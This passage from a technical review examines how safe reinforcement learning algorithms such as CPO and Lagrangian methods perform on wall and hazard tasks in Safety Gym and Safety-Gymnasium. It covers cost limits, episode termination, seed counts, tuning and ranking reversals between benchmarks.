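With a limit of 0, all four algorithms complete more episodes safely in the boundary task. With a limit of 15, three of the four do better in the hazard task. Whether hazards seem to make most of these algorithms less safe therefore depends on the limit. The tasks differ in robot as well as geometry, and some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between seeds, so the reversal is suggestive at best.

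This may be because the reward in Circle draws the car towards the boundary on every lap, so the car can use part of its cost budget in almost every episode. When hazards are placed randomly, some layouts leave the direct route clear, so the same average cost may come from fewer episodes.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that on easier tasks, including Car Circle, the looser limit made algorithms less safe without substantially improving rewards. Their figures support this for the Lagrangian methods but not for CPO, whose safe reward in Car Circle rose from 0.96 to 8.3. CPO hardly learned the task at a limit of zero, so its safety probability of 0.99 is little evidence that it can stay inside a boundary while circling at speed.

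Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show why the effect of a cost limit is hard to predict. They trained agents with many fixed penalty weights in four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks and plotted the final return and cost against the weight. The best weight, where the cost curve crosses the limit (25 in these plots), varied from task to task, and return fell at higher weights. A stricter limit would move the crossing to a higher weight, and the amount of return lost would depend on the shape of that task's curves. Testing an algorithm at two or three limits in each environment would show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of limit.

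### Ending the episode or letting it continue

Ending a Safety Gym episode at the first violation caps its cost at 1, so a researcher who does this but keeps the cost limit of 25 has in effect removed the constraint.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) modified Safety Gym's Goal task so that touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They then ran CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian with limits of 0 and 25. A limit of 0 worked best, but even then both algorithms had fairly high failure rates. The algorithms had learned risky policies that earned reward quickly and often crashed early.

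The paper's own method, which learns how large a penalty to give for unsafe states, failed far less often in this version. In the original task, where episodes continue after a violation, it still had fewer violations during training than the other algorithms but struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues explain that their theory only covers unsafe states that end the episode. The termination rule can therefore favour one method over another even when the hazards are the same.

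Episodic cost can also understate danger when episodes end early. If one agent crashes after 20 steps and another after 500, both have an episodic cost of 1, but their cost rates are 0.05 and 0.002. Eckel and colleagues found a milder case in a hopping-robot task where episodes can end early. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower episodic cost than SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC, which accounts for episode length, was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76.

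A simple remedy for evaluation is to let every episode continue and record the step of the first violation. The same log gives both the total cost and the result that termination would have produced. This doesn't undo the effects of termination on training, because an agent that restarts after each mistake gathers different experience from one that continues.

### Seeds and tuning budgets

An average over seeds can hide unsafe policies, as with WCSAC in Circle2D. For TRPO-Lagrangian in a task with a speed limit, Wagner and colleagues report a safety probability of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5 over five seeds. Three policies that were always safe and two that never were would give roughly those figures.

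A difference between environments is hard to detect with few seeds. Suppose final cost has a standard deviation of 20 across seeds in each environment. With three seeds per environment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean cost extends about 45 either side of the estimate, so a rise from 20 to 60 could be due to chance. The interval extends about 29 either side with five seeds and about 19 with ten, the number Spoor and colleagues used.

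The number of test episodes matters too, especially when layouts are random. If an agent has no violations in 100 independent episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% per episode, at 95% confidence. After ten clean episodes, it could be as high as 26%.

Uneven tuning across environments or algorithms creates false differences between them. Wagner and colleagues searched for a good value of their method's new parameter, then used it in all tasks. They left the other algorithms at a software library's default settings, except for the cost limit, which they set to 0. Those defaults may suit the positive limits that most work uses, so part of the gap between the methods could come from tuning. More adjustable settings don't automatically make an algorithm perform better. Spoor and colleagues compared the usual penalty update with the version from Stooke and colleagues,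 which could reduce oscillation but needed careful tuning and did not perform consistently better.

Picking the best of several settings also makes an agent look safer than it is. Suppose nine settings are equally good and each measured cost has a standard error of 10. The lowest of the nine will on average be about 15 below the true cost. If a researcher tries nine settings in the walled room and only one among hazards, the hazards will seem to add about 15 to the cost on average, even if they add nothing. Trying the same number of settings in each environment removes most of this bias, and rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes the rest.

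## When the ranking reversed: CPO and Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym

In the 2017 experiments that introduced CPO, Achiam and colleagues found that it held cost close to the limit throughout training, while a Lagrangian method repeatedly over- and undershot. The ranking reversed in the next large comparison, published in November 2019, when Ray and colleagues found that two Lagrangian methods stayed near the limit in Safety Gym and CPO exceeded it. Both groups trained new policies in every environment, so this is a case of algorithm transfer. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so CPO is unlikely to have lost through misuse.

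### How each method sets the penalty weight

CPO collects a batch of episodes with the current policy, whose network has parameters $\theta_k$. Near those parameters it treats expected reward and expected cost as straight-line functions and solves

$$\max_{\theta}\ g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta.$$

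The gradients *g* and *b* are the directions in which expected reward and expected cost rise fastest. The number *c* is the current cost minus the limit, so it is negative when the policy's cost is below the limit. The matrix *H* measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the policy's action probabilities. The condition with δ defines a trust region, which keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for the straight-line approximation to be roughly right.

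The solution is a step in the direction $H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$, where ν is a penalty weight on cost that CPO recalculates at every update. If no step inside the trust region would bring the predicted cost back to the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces cost without regard to reward. In either case, a line search shortens the step if the approximation proves too optimistic on the batch data.

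Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound. If an update solves the trust-region problem exactly, before any straight-line approximation, the new policy's discounted cost exceeds the limit by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old one. With the paper's settings, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, this comes to about 5,600ε. Discounted cost can't exceed 200 when each step costs at most 1, so the bound says nothing useful unless ε is below about 0.035. How close CPO stays to the limit in practice is therefore a question for experiments.

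A Lagrangian method instead carries its penalty weight λ over from one update to the next and adjusts it a little each time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. λ may need many updates to reach the right level, and the policy can violate the constraint in the meantime. CPO can respond to a violation in a single update, but it keeps no record of earlier violations.

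### The original tests included hazards

Achiam and colleagues trained CPO on five combinations of robot and task. The robots were Point, a simple mass that moves on a plane; Ant, which has four legs; and Humanoid, which has two.

| Task | Safe set | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Full episodes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | strip 5 units wide | 50–65 | 5 | about 770–1,000 |
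| Ant-Circle | strip 6 units wide | 500 | 10 | 200 |
| Humanoid-Circle | strip 5 units wide | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Point-Gather | everywhere except eight bombs | 15 | 0.1 | about 3,300 |
| Ant-Gather | everywhere except eight bombs | 500 | 0.2 | 200 |

In Circle, the safe set is the strip between two parallel lines, which is convex. The circle that earns the most reward has a radius of 15 for Point and 10 for the other robots, so most of it lies outside the strip. In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. The safe set is non-convex because the bombs are in the interior, and they appear anew at the start of each episode. Two of CPO's five original tests were Gather tasks, so they included a kind of hazard that was absent from the safety layer's reference experiments.

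Point-Gather is demanding in one respect, because its cost limit of 0.1 allows the agent to hit only one bomb in ten episodes. It is otherwise much easier than Safety Gym. An episode lasts only 15 steps, and touching a bomb adds 1 to the cost once, whereas a Safety Gym hazard adds 1 for every step the robot spends inside it.

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method, primal-dual optimisation (PDO), which they gave the same trust-region updates as CPO. They ran five seeds for the Point tasks and ten for the others. CPO approximately enforced the cost limit in all five tasks and tracked it almost exactly in both Point tasks. PDO usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In Ant-Circle, PDO stayed roughly within the limit until around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and cost rose faster than the penalty weight. Starting the penalty weight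 at 1,000 instead of 0 kept cost down in the Point tasks but could sharply reduce the reward.

A failure predictor also helped CPO in Circle. This small network estimated the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 steps for Point or 20 for the other robots. Achiam and colleagues added this probability to the cost for both CPO and PDO, which gave the algorithms a safety margin and some warning before a violation. The published comparison curves for these tasks show the cost with this addition, not the true cost. In a separate experiment without the predictor, CPO was still "nearly constraint-satisfying". Point-Gather did not use the predictor, and Ant-Gather used it with a weight of only 0.01.

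### Eighteen environments later

Ray and colleagues combined the Lagrangian approach with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and compared the resulting methods with CPO. The table gives normalised return, then normalised violation, both scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

| Environments | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | TRPO, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.784 / 0.593 | 0.240 / 0.026 | 0.331 / 0.018 | 1.094 / 1.132 |
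| Level 1 | 0.946 / 0.757 | 0.354 / 0.034 | 0.509 / 0.024 | 1.127 / 1.225 |
| Level 2 | 0.621 / 0.428 | 0.126 / 0.019 | 0.153 / 0.013 | 1.061 / 1.040 |
| Point robot | 1.005 / 0.353 | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.565 / 0.014 | 1.436 / 0.975 |
| Car robot | 0.794 / 0.361 | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 1.158 / 0.909 |
| Doggo robot | 0.552 / 1.065 | 0.000 / 0.021 | 0.054 / 0.019 | 0.688 / 1.513 |

If PPO had a cost of 75 in some environment, CPO's score of 0.353 for the Point robot would correspond to a cost of about 43, and TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.014 to a cost of about 26.

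The four-legged Doggo accounts for 60% of CPO's average violation across the suite. With this robot, CPO exceeded the limit by more than unconstrained PPO did. But CPO is built on TRPO, and unconstrained TRPO exceeded the limit by even more, so the constraint had some effect. With the Point and Car robots, which are easy to steer, CPO still exceeded the limit, but by about a third as much as PPO.

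CPO's lower violation score at level 2 doesn't mean that it became safer there, because the unconstrained agents' costs jumped between the two levels.

In Safety Gym, CPO's normalised cost rate over the whole of training was 0.646, compared with 0.245 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.265 for TRPO-Lagrangian. This is the more surprising part of the reversal, because CPO's advantage had been its behaviour during training. The Lagrangian methods' good final costs are less surprising, since the 2017 paper already reported that its Lagrangian method usually met the limit in the end.

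### How much return the Lagrangian methods gave up

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that meets the limit above any agent that breaks it, regardless of return. PPO-Lagrangian therefore ranks above CPO with Doggo, even though PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.0. A robot that hardly goes anywhere can easily avoid hazards. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe locomotion, although Doggo learned to walk well with unconstrained ones.

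The published averages allow a rough check on whether an algorithm learned to avoid hazards or just became less active. If standing still incurs no cost, an agent that acts like PPO in a fraction *p* of its episodes and stands still in the rest would have a normalised return and a normalised cost rate of *p*. An algorithm that has learned to go round hazards should therefore have a normalised return well above its normalised cost rate.

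| Environments | CPO, return / cost rate | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.784 / 0.646 | 0.240 / 0.245 | 0.331 / 0.265 |
| Level 2 | 0.621 / 0.566 | 0.126 / 0.190 | 0.153 / 0.195 |
| Point robot | 1.005 / 0.514 | 0.348 / 0.278 | 0.565 / 0.274 |

Over the whole suite, PPO-Lagrangian did no better than the imaginary agent, and at level 2 both Lagrangian methods did worse. This suggests that in the dense layouts the Lagrangian methods met the cost limit largely by doing less. The comparison is crude, because the returns come from the end of training while the cost rates cover all of it, and because moving objects in some environments can hit a robot that stands still.

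Both approaches did better with the Point robot. CPO matched PPO's return at about half its cost rate, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return at 27% of its cost rate. Some of this is because TRPO outperformed PPO here. Compared with unconstrained TRPO, CPO kept 70% of the return at 53% of the cost rate, and TRPO-Lagrangian kept 39% at 28%. The two constrained algorithms seem to have been about equally good at earning reward without touching hazards, but CPO had trouble holding cost at the level the researchers had chosen.

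### Why CPO exceeded the limit

Ray and colleagues state that their result contradicts the 2017 paper. They attribute the violations to approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments are harder than those in which CPO had been tested before. However, they ran no experiment to isolate a cause, and much had changed between the two papers.

CPO tracked its limit in Point-Gather, where bombs appeared in new places every episode, so neither non-convex geometry nor changing layouts is enough to explain its failure in Safety Gym. The 2017 experiments provide little evidence about whether CPO can track its limit in long episodes among hazards that the robot perceives only through coarse lidar.

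Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor, which probably would have reduced the violations somewhat. But its absence is unlikely to account for all the excess violations in Safety Gym, because removing it did little harm in 2017. Point-Gather had no predictor either, and CPO came close to its limits in Circle without one.

The cost limit was also tighter in Safety Gym than in Circle. After discounting, Circle's limits let Point spend roughly 10% of its time outside the strip and the other robots about 5%, compared with 2.5% in Safety Gym. But the Lagrangian methods had the same limit as CPO in 2019, so the tighter limit alone doesn't explain why only CPO's results suffered.

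A more promising explanation starts from the amount of data behind each update. In Safety Gym, a batch contained 30 episodes for Point and Car and 60 for Doggo, while Point-Gather had more than 3,000. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 50, an average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 9, more than a third of the limit. In Point-Gather, the standard error would be about 5% of the limit. (Humanoid-Circle had only 50 episodes per batch and CPO coped, so small batches can't be the only cause.)

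Noise in the cost gradient *b* is worse than noise in the cost itself, because it pushes cost upward. CPO is supposed to remove the part of the reward gradient that would increase cost, but a noisy estimate of *b* points partly in irrelevant directions, so CPO removes too little. Suppose the policy is exactly at the cost limit, and the noise is as large as the true cost gradient and at right angles to both the true cost and reward gradients. CPO then removes only half of the harmful part, and cost rises when CPO predicts that it will stay level.

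Suppose errors like this add 3 to the cost at every update and the limit is 25. A CPO update meant to bring cost to 25 brings it to 28 instead. The next update is meant to reduce cost by 3, but the error adds 3 again, so cost stays at 28 indefinitely. A Lagrangian method keeps raising its penalty weight as long as cost exceeds the limit, so the weight eventually becomes large enough to cancel the error. Stooke and colleagues make a similar point about their own controller, which needs an accumulating term to eliminate violations that would otherwise persist. This would explain why approximation errors hurt CPO more than the Lagrangian methods, although none of these papers tests this explanation directly.

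Tuning may also have contributed. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO took unsafe steps with the ant and the humanoid unless one parameter reduced the influence of distant future events on the cost estimates. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand, used larger networks than the 2017 paper, and warned that their results don't represent the best each class could do. Their use of three seeds per environment matters less, because eighteen environments give 54 runs per algorithm and the gap between 0.593 and 0.018 is too wide to attribute to unlucky seeds.

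### Later implementations of CPO

The best evidence that CPO can do better comes from Gronauer, who tested it in Bullet-Safety-Gym in 2022, also without the failure predictor. With settings tuned separately for each task, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each met the cost limit in 13 of 16 tasks. In the eight tasks with bombs or obstacles, CPO met it in seven and TRPO-Lagrangian in six.

Gronauer reports that CPO satisfied its limit, and gives much of the credit to how he handled exploration noise, the random variation that the policy adds to its actions during training. He reduced the noise gradually to zero and evaluated the finished policies without any. He contrasts this with the Safety Gym experiments, where the noise was constant. If a robot's intended path passes 0.05 from a hazard, for example, random deviations of 0.1 will often carry it inside.

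His CPO also took smaller steps, which make straight-line approximations more accurate. The largest trust region he tried for it had δ = 0.001, a tenth of the 2017 value. He chose the best of nine settings in each task as well, so the improvement may have several causes. Bullet-Safety-Gym also has different tasks and a different physics simulator, so his results don't establish that the same changes would bring CPO within the limit in Safety Gym.

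The ranking depended on the task. TRPO-Lagrangian outperformed the other constrained algorithms in 10 of the 16 tasks, usually by earning more reward within the limit. It did worse in Gather, where it exceeded the limit with the ball and the car, while CPO stayed below the limit with every robot. Gather is the hazard task in which Achiam and colleagues found CPO's original advantage in 2017, so part of that advantage reappeared five years later in new code.

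*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) reports a similar result for some of its speed limits. It trained simulated robots, with ten seeds each, in environments that had no hazards and where cost depended on the robot's speed. The table gives the average costs for three of the robots.

| Robot | Cost limit | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 100.25 | 107.82 | 98.78 |
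| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 150.05 | 164.93 | 151.53 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 80.39 | 87.57 | 81.29 |

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian met all three limits, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded all three by 5% to 9%. The results therefore favour CPO over TRPO-Lagrangian, but not over Lagrangian methods in general.

*Saute RL* (2022) found almost no difference between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on a task called Car Goal. Their average costs during training were 16.75 and 16.65, compared with 19.88 for an unconstrained agent, with nearly identical task scores. This result matched neither the 2017 ranking nor the 2019 one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on CPO's trust-region update.

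The later results support the conclusion that the version of CPO in the 2019 benchmark, with its batch sizes, noise and settings, could not stay within a limit of 25 in Safety Gym. They make it hard to conclude more broadly that CPO is unsuited to hazards.

### Repairing the Lagrangian method instead

Achiam, who invented CPO, writes in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that Safety Gym made it possible to "find the limits of CPO" and prompted work in a different direction. That work was the PID Lagrangian method, which he developed with Stooke and Abbeel.

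Winning the comparison had not made the Lagrangian methods stable. Stooke and colleagues saw cost oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most Safety Gym environments. They explain this by treating training as a physical system. Let *x* be the policy's parameters, *e*(*x*) the excess of cost over the limit, and α the learning rate of the penalty weight. In a simplified version with an equality constraint, the parameters follow

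$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, e(x)\,\nabla e(x) = 0,$$

where each dot is a rate of change over the course of training and *A* depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. This has the form of the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and *A* acts as friction. With too little friction, the policy swings past the limit and back again.

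The remedy comes from the PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. After each batch of episodes, the method sets the penalty weight to

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, and *I* is the accumulated excess, which can't fall below zero. The term ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method. The proportional term only ever adds to the friction in the equation above.

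In the earlier example, cost fell from 65 to 45 to 25 under a limit of 25. If we keep that example's step size as $K_I = 0.01$ and add $K_P = 0.01$, the weights change from 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The weight is now highest while cost is far above the limit, and it falls as cost comes down. The derivative term can raise the weight even before cost reaches the limit. If cost rises from 5 to 20 and $K_D$ is also 0.01, the weight becomes −0.05 + 0.15 = 0.10.

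Stooke and colleagues tested the proportional term in four Safety Gym environments, with four runs per setting. The term reduced total excess cost over training in all four environments for a wide range of $K_I$ values. In level 2 of the Goal task with Doggo, it also reached combinations of high return and low excess cost that the ordinary method did not reach with any $K_I$ they tried. Raising $K_I$ alone also stopped the oscillations, but the penalty weight then jumped between extremes and the agent's return was lower.

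Some of the return that the Lagrangian methods gave up was therefore avoidable. It is harder to say how much of the 2019 shortfall the new method recovered. Stooke and colleagues call their results a new state of the art over the earlier benchmark, but they changed the cost limit in three of the four environments. They set it to 50 in two and to 200 in a Doggo task, which is eight times the limit that Ray and colleagues used. Their policy network also had a memory, which may help a robot that has to remember hazards between lidar readings. Their comparison with the ordinary Lagrangian method is fair, since both methods had the same network and limits, but they did not run CPO.

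Outside that paper, the evidence for PID control is mixed. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between the PID version and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. In Car Goal, the PID version had a lower average cost than TRPO-Lagrangian (13.72 against 16.65), but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, against 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Spoor and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for the PID update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The paper treats the ordinary and PID updates as special cases of this method and reports better results in simulation.

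A Lagrangian method can also fail in a new environment because the rewards there are on a different scale, even if the hazards are the same. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy, but the penalty weight has to be 10 times larger to balance the rewards. When Stooke and colleagues rescaled the rewards in the simplest Goal task and kept the same controller settings, learning changed dramatically. When they also rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, learning was nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

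Spoor and colleagues showed in fixed-weight experiments that different tasks can call for different penalty weights even without such a deliberate change. An adaptive weight can reach the new value by itself, but a starting weight and learning rate that suited a walled room may make it adjust slowly or unstably among hazards. Before blaming the hazards for a Lagrangian method's failure, a researcher should plot the penalty weight over training. If it is still climbing when training stops, the method has not had time to find the right weight.

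## The same algorithm on wall tasks and hazard tasks

The 2017 and 2019 papers differ in too many ways to show whether hazards made CPO do worse. Safety-Gymnasium allows a narrower comparison, because the same robots can attempt its Circle task, which has walls with nothing between them, and its Goal, Push and Button tasks, which have hazards in the interior. In the largest published set of results, it is far more common for an algorithm to exceed the cost limit in Circle and stay within it in Goal than the reverse. If hazards are what makes algorithms unsafe, the reverse should be common.

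### What stays the same and what changes

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained PPO and eight constrained algorithms with five robots: Point, Car, Racecar and the four-legged Ant and Doggo. Each algorithm kept the same settings on every task, except that the legged robots had larger networks, and the cost limit was always 25.

Using the same code throughout matters a great deal, because the same algorithm can have very different costs in different implementations. When Ji and colleagues ran CPO in Point Goal, its cost was about 28 in their own library, 50 in Ray and colleagues' code, and 51 in Gronauer's. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit in Ji and colleagues' library (38) but not in Ray and colleagues' code (19).

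The reward still differs between the tasks. In Circle it is

$$R = \frac{v^{\top}[-y,\,x]}{1 + \big|\,\lVert(x,y)\rVert - d\,\big|},$$

where (*x*, *y*) is the robot's position, *v* its velocity and *d* the radius of the target circle. The robot earns most by driving fast around that circle, but every step with $|x| > x_{\text{lim}}$ costs 1. A robot that follows the whole circle at a steady speed spends a share $(2/\pi)\arccos(x_{\text{lim}}/d)$ of its time outside the walls. With $x_{\text{lim}} = 0.7d$, for example, that is about half.

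In Goal, the robot earns reward for approaching and reaching targets, and hazards are only sometimes in the way. *CRAX*, whose Goal and Circle tasks are derived from these, plots episodes that show how the two tasks differ. In Goal, a PPO agent reached 33 targets by cutting through hazards. An agent trained with CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and lowering cost, reached 31 while avoiding most hazards. In Circle, the PPO agent circled outside the boundary for the entire episode.

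The layout and observations also differ. Circle's walls stay in place, whereas Goal's hazards are in new positions each episode. Wagner and colleagues list 28 input values for the Point robot in Circle, 60 in Goal and 76 in Push. Point's own sensors supply 12 of these in each task. The remaining 16, 48 and 64 fit one, three and four sets of 16 lidar readings, with one set for each type of object. If the inputs are divided this way, the robot in Circle probably detects the circle but not the walls, and has to work out where they are.

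### Most failures are at the walls

The table gives the results for Point at level 1. Ji and colleagues averaged them over several seeds but don't report exactly how many seeds they used or how much the results varied between them. CPPO-PID is the PID Lagrangian method, and RCPO is another Lagrangian method. PCPO and CUP first improve the policy and then project it back towards the limit. FOCOPS solves nearly the same problem as CPO but uses simpler updates.

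| Algorithm | Circle, return / cost | Goal, return / cost | Cost rank in Circle | Cost rank in Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 54.6 / 202.5 | 26.3 / 48.2 | – | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47.0 / 23.3 | 12.5 / 37.6 | 3 | 8 |
| CPPO-PID | 93.8 / 52.2 | 8.2 / 26.3 | 7 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 90.9 / 33.8 | 19.0 / 22.9 | 4 | 3 |
| RCPO | 90.7 / 35.5 | 13.9 / 24.7 | 5 | 4 |
| CPO | 92.1 / 43.5 | 20.5 / 27.4 | 6 | 6 |
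| PCPO | 72.8 / 56.5 | 18.8 / 20.5 | 8 | 2 |
| CUP | 45.0 / 15.5 | 12.0 / 18.2 | 1 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 46.1 / 22.4 | 14.8 / 33.0 | 2 | 7 |

As expected, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS meet the limit on wall tasks and exceed it on hazard tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and PCPO do the reverse. There are 40 pairs of results across all five robots.

| Robot | Within the limit in both tasks | Only in Circle | Only in Goal | In neither |
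|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Doggo | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Racecar | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 21 | 11 |

Some of these results are very close to the limit, such as RCPO's cost of 26.0 in Circle with Ant. Even if all costs up to 30 counted as acceptable, the totals would still be 4 for "only in Circle" and 20 for "only in Goal".

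Many of the agents that were safe only in Goal hardly did the task. Of the 21, seven earned at least half of PPO's return, and the other 14 earned less than a third. For example, CPPO-PID with Doggo had zero cost but a return of 0.13, compared with 43.1 for PPO.

Suppose success means meeting the limit and also earning at least half of PPO's return. Then seven of the 40 results in Circle are successes, and so are seven of the 40 in Goal. No algorithm succeeds in both tasks with the same robot. (That last result depends on the threshold. At 40% of PPO's return, PPO-Lagrangian with Car and CUP with Point would succeed in both.)

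PPO is also a weak baseline in Circle. With Point, several constrained algorithms earned around 90, while PPO earned 55. The three algorithms that met the limit earned between 45 and 47, so they may have stayed inside partly by circling more slowly or less consistently.

### Does the ranking survive?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For *n* algorithms without ties,

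$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $D_i$ is the difference between algorithm *i*'s two ranks. In the Point table, PPO-Lagrangian drops from 3rd to 8th, so its squared difference is 25. Going down the table, the squares are 25, 4, 1, 1, 0, 36, 0 and 25, which add up to 92. With *n* = 8, ρ is 1 − 552/504 = −0.10, so an algorithm's rank at the walls says practically nothing about its rank among hazards.

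Hazards may not be the reason the algorithms' order changes. The order could change just as much between two walled tasks, because of noise or because the algorithms respond differently to small changes. Circle has a second level that also has only walls (presumably four instead of two), so comparing the order on the two levels can test this.

| Robot | ρ, Circle against Goal, both level 1 | ρ, Circle level 1 against Circle level 2 |
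|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Car | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Doggo | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Point | −0.10 | 0.24 |
| Racecar | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The ranking is somewhat more consistent from one walled task to another, but not reliably so. With Racecar, CPO had the lowest cost at level 1 of Circle and the highest at level 2, while CUP went from highest to lowest. With eight algorithms, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of the Circle–Goal correlations reaches that threshold.

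### Cost before any constraint

The wall tasks look so hard partly because an unconstrained agent violates the constraint so often in them. In Circle, PPO's cost ranges from 203 with Point to 829 with Doggo, so an agent has to reduce that cost by 88% to 97% to meet the limit. In Goal, PPO's cost is between 45 and 106, so a reduction of 45% to 77% is enough.

For Point, a cost limit of 25 is 12% of PPO's cost in Circle but 52% of its cost in Goal. An equally strict limit in Goal would be about 6. The lowest cost any constrained algorithm reached in Goal was 18, although the limit didn't require any of them to go below 25.

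The other tasks in the suite show how far this explanation goes. All the figures are for level 1 where a task has levels.

| Task | Source of cost | PPO's average cost | Results within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | hazards | 76 | 27 of 40 |
| Goal | hazards | 63 | 25 of 40 |
| Button | hazards and moving objects | 239 | 13 of 40 |
| Circle | walls | 411 | 8 of 40 |
| Velocity | speed limit | 742 | 44 of 48 |

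Among the first four tasks, those with a high unconstrained cost have few safe results, whether they have walls or hazards. Velocity is an exception, because its six robots earn reward for running fast and PPO exceeds the speed limit most of the time, but the constrained algorithms nearly always learn to obey it. One likely reason is that a robot can measure its own speed and slow down anywhere, without knowing where it is.

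The Velocity results are also hard to explain by convexity. The set of speeds below a limit is convex, as is the space between Circle's walls, yet the algorithms met the limit in 92% of cases in one task and 20% in the other.

### A limit of zero turns the comparison round

Wagner and colleagues tested the same eight algorithms at level 2 with a cost limit of 0, using the same library and five seeds. They added P3O, which penalises cost above the limit, the CPO variant C-TRPO, and their own SB-TRPO. The table compares their Car results with those of Ji and colleagues, also at level 2. Each cell gives return, then cost.

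| Algorithm | Circle, limit 25 | Goal, limit 25 | Circle, limit 0 | Goal, limit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 16.3 / 29.9 | 0.6 / 16.8 | 8.7 / 22 | 2.6 / 54 |
| CPPO-PID | 30.8 / 40.4 | 0.1 / 23.1 | 1.3 / 27 | −0.8 / 23 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.2 / 54.2 | 3.3 / 47.2 | 13 / 18 | 0.3 / 16 |
| RCPO | 33.7 / 42.2 | 2.6 / 25.5 | 11 / 13 | 0.3 / 16 |
| CPO | 33.4 / 79.0 | 3.6 / 32.6 | 1.0 / 1.0 | −0.9 / 13 |
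| PCPO | 27.9 / 70.4 | 1.8 / 57.8 | 12 / 4.4 | −1.0 / 17 |
| CUP | 14.7 / 15.5 | 2.5 / 125.8 | 9.6 / 48 | 6.1 / 110 |
| FOCOPS | 15.6 / 31.2 | 3.3 / 23.0 | 8.4 / 3.9 | 6.0 / 86 |
| P3O | – | – | 7.6 / 11 | 0.7 / 40 |
| C-TRPO | – | – | 0.6 / 3.9 | −2.1 / 8.5 |
| SB-TRPO | – | – | 7.5 / 0.3 | 2.1 / 18 |

With a cost limit of 25, seven of the eight algorithms have a lower cost in Goal, the hazard task, than in Circle, the wall task, but with a limit of 0, nine of the eleven have a higher cost in Goal. No algorithm averages exactly zero in either task, so the number that meet the limit can't be used to compare the tasks. However, several come close to zero in Circle and none does in Goal. At limit 0, the rank correlation between costs in the two tasks is 0.46. FOCOPS drops the most places, from joint third in Circle to tenth in Goal.

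An earlier comparison of safety probabilities also suggested this reversal, but it used the Car robot for walls and the Point robot for hazards. Here the robot is the same for both, which makes the reversal more convincing.

The limit can't be the only difference between the two papers, though. FOCOPS had a cost of 23 in Goal with a limit of 25 and a cost of 86 with a limit of 0, and a stricter limit should not make the cost nearly four times as high. Wagner and colleagues measured cost over the last 50 training episodes, whereas Ji and colleagues used separate evaluations. Comparing two tasks within the same paper is therefore more reliable than comparing results across papers.

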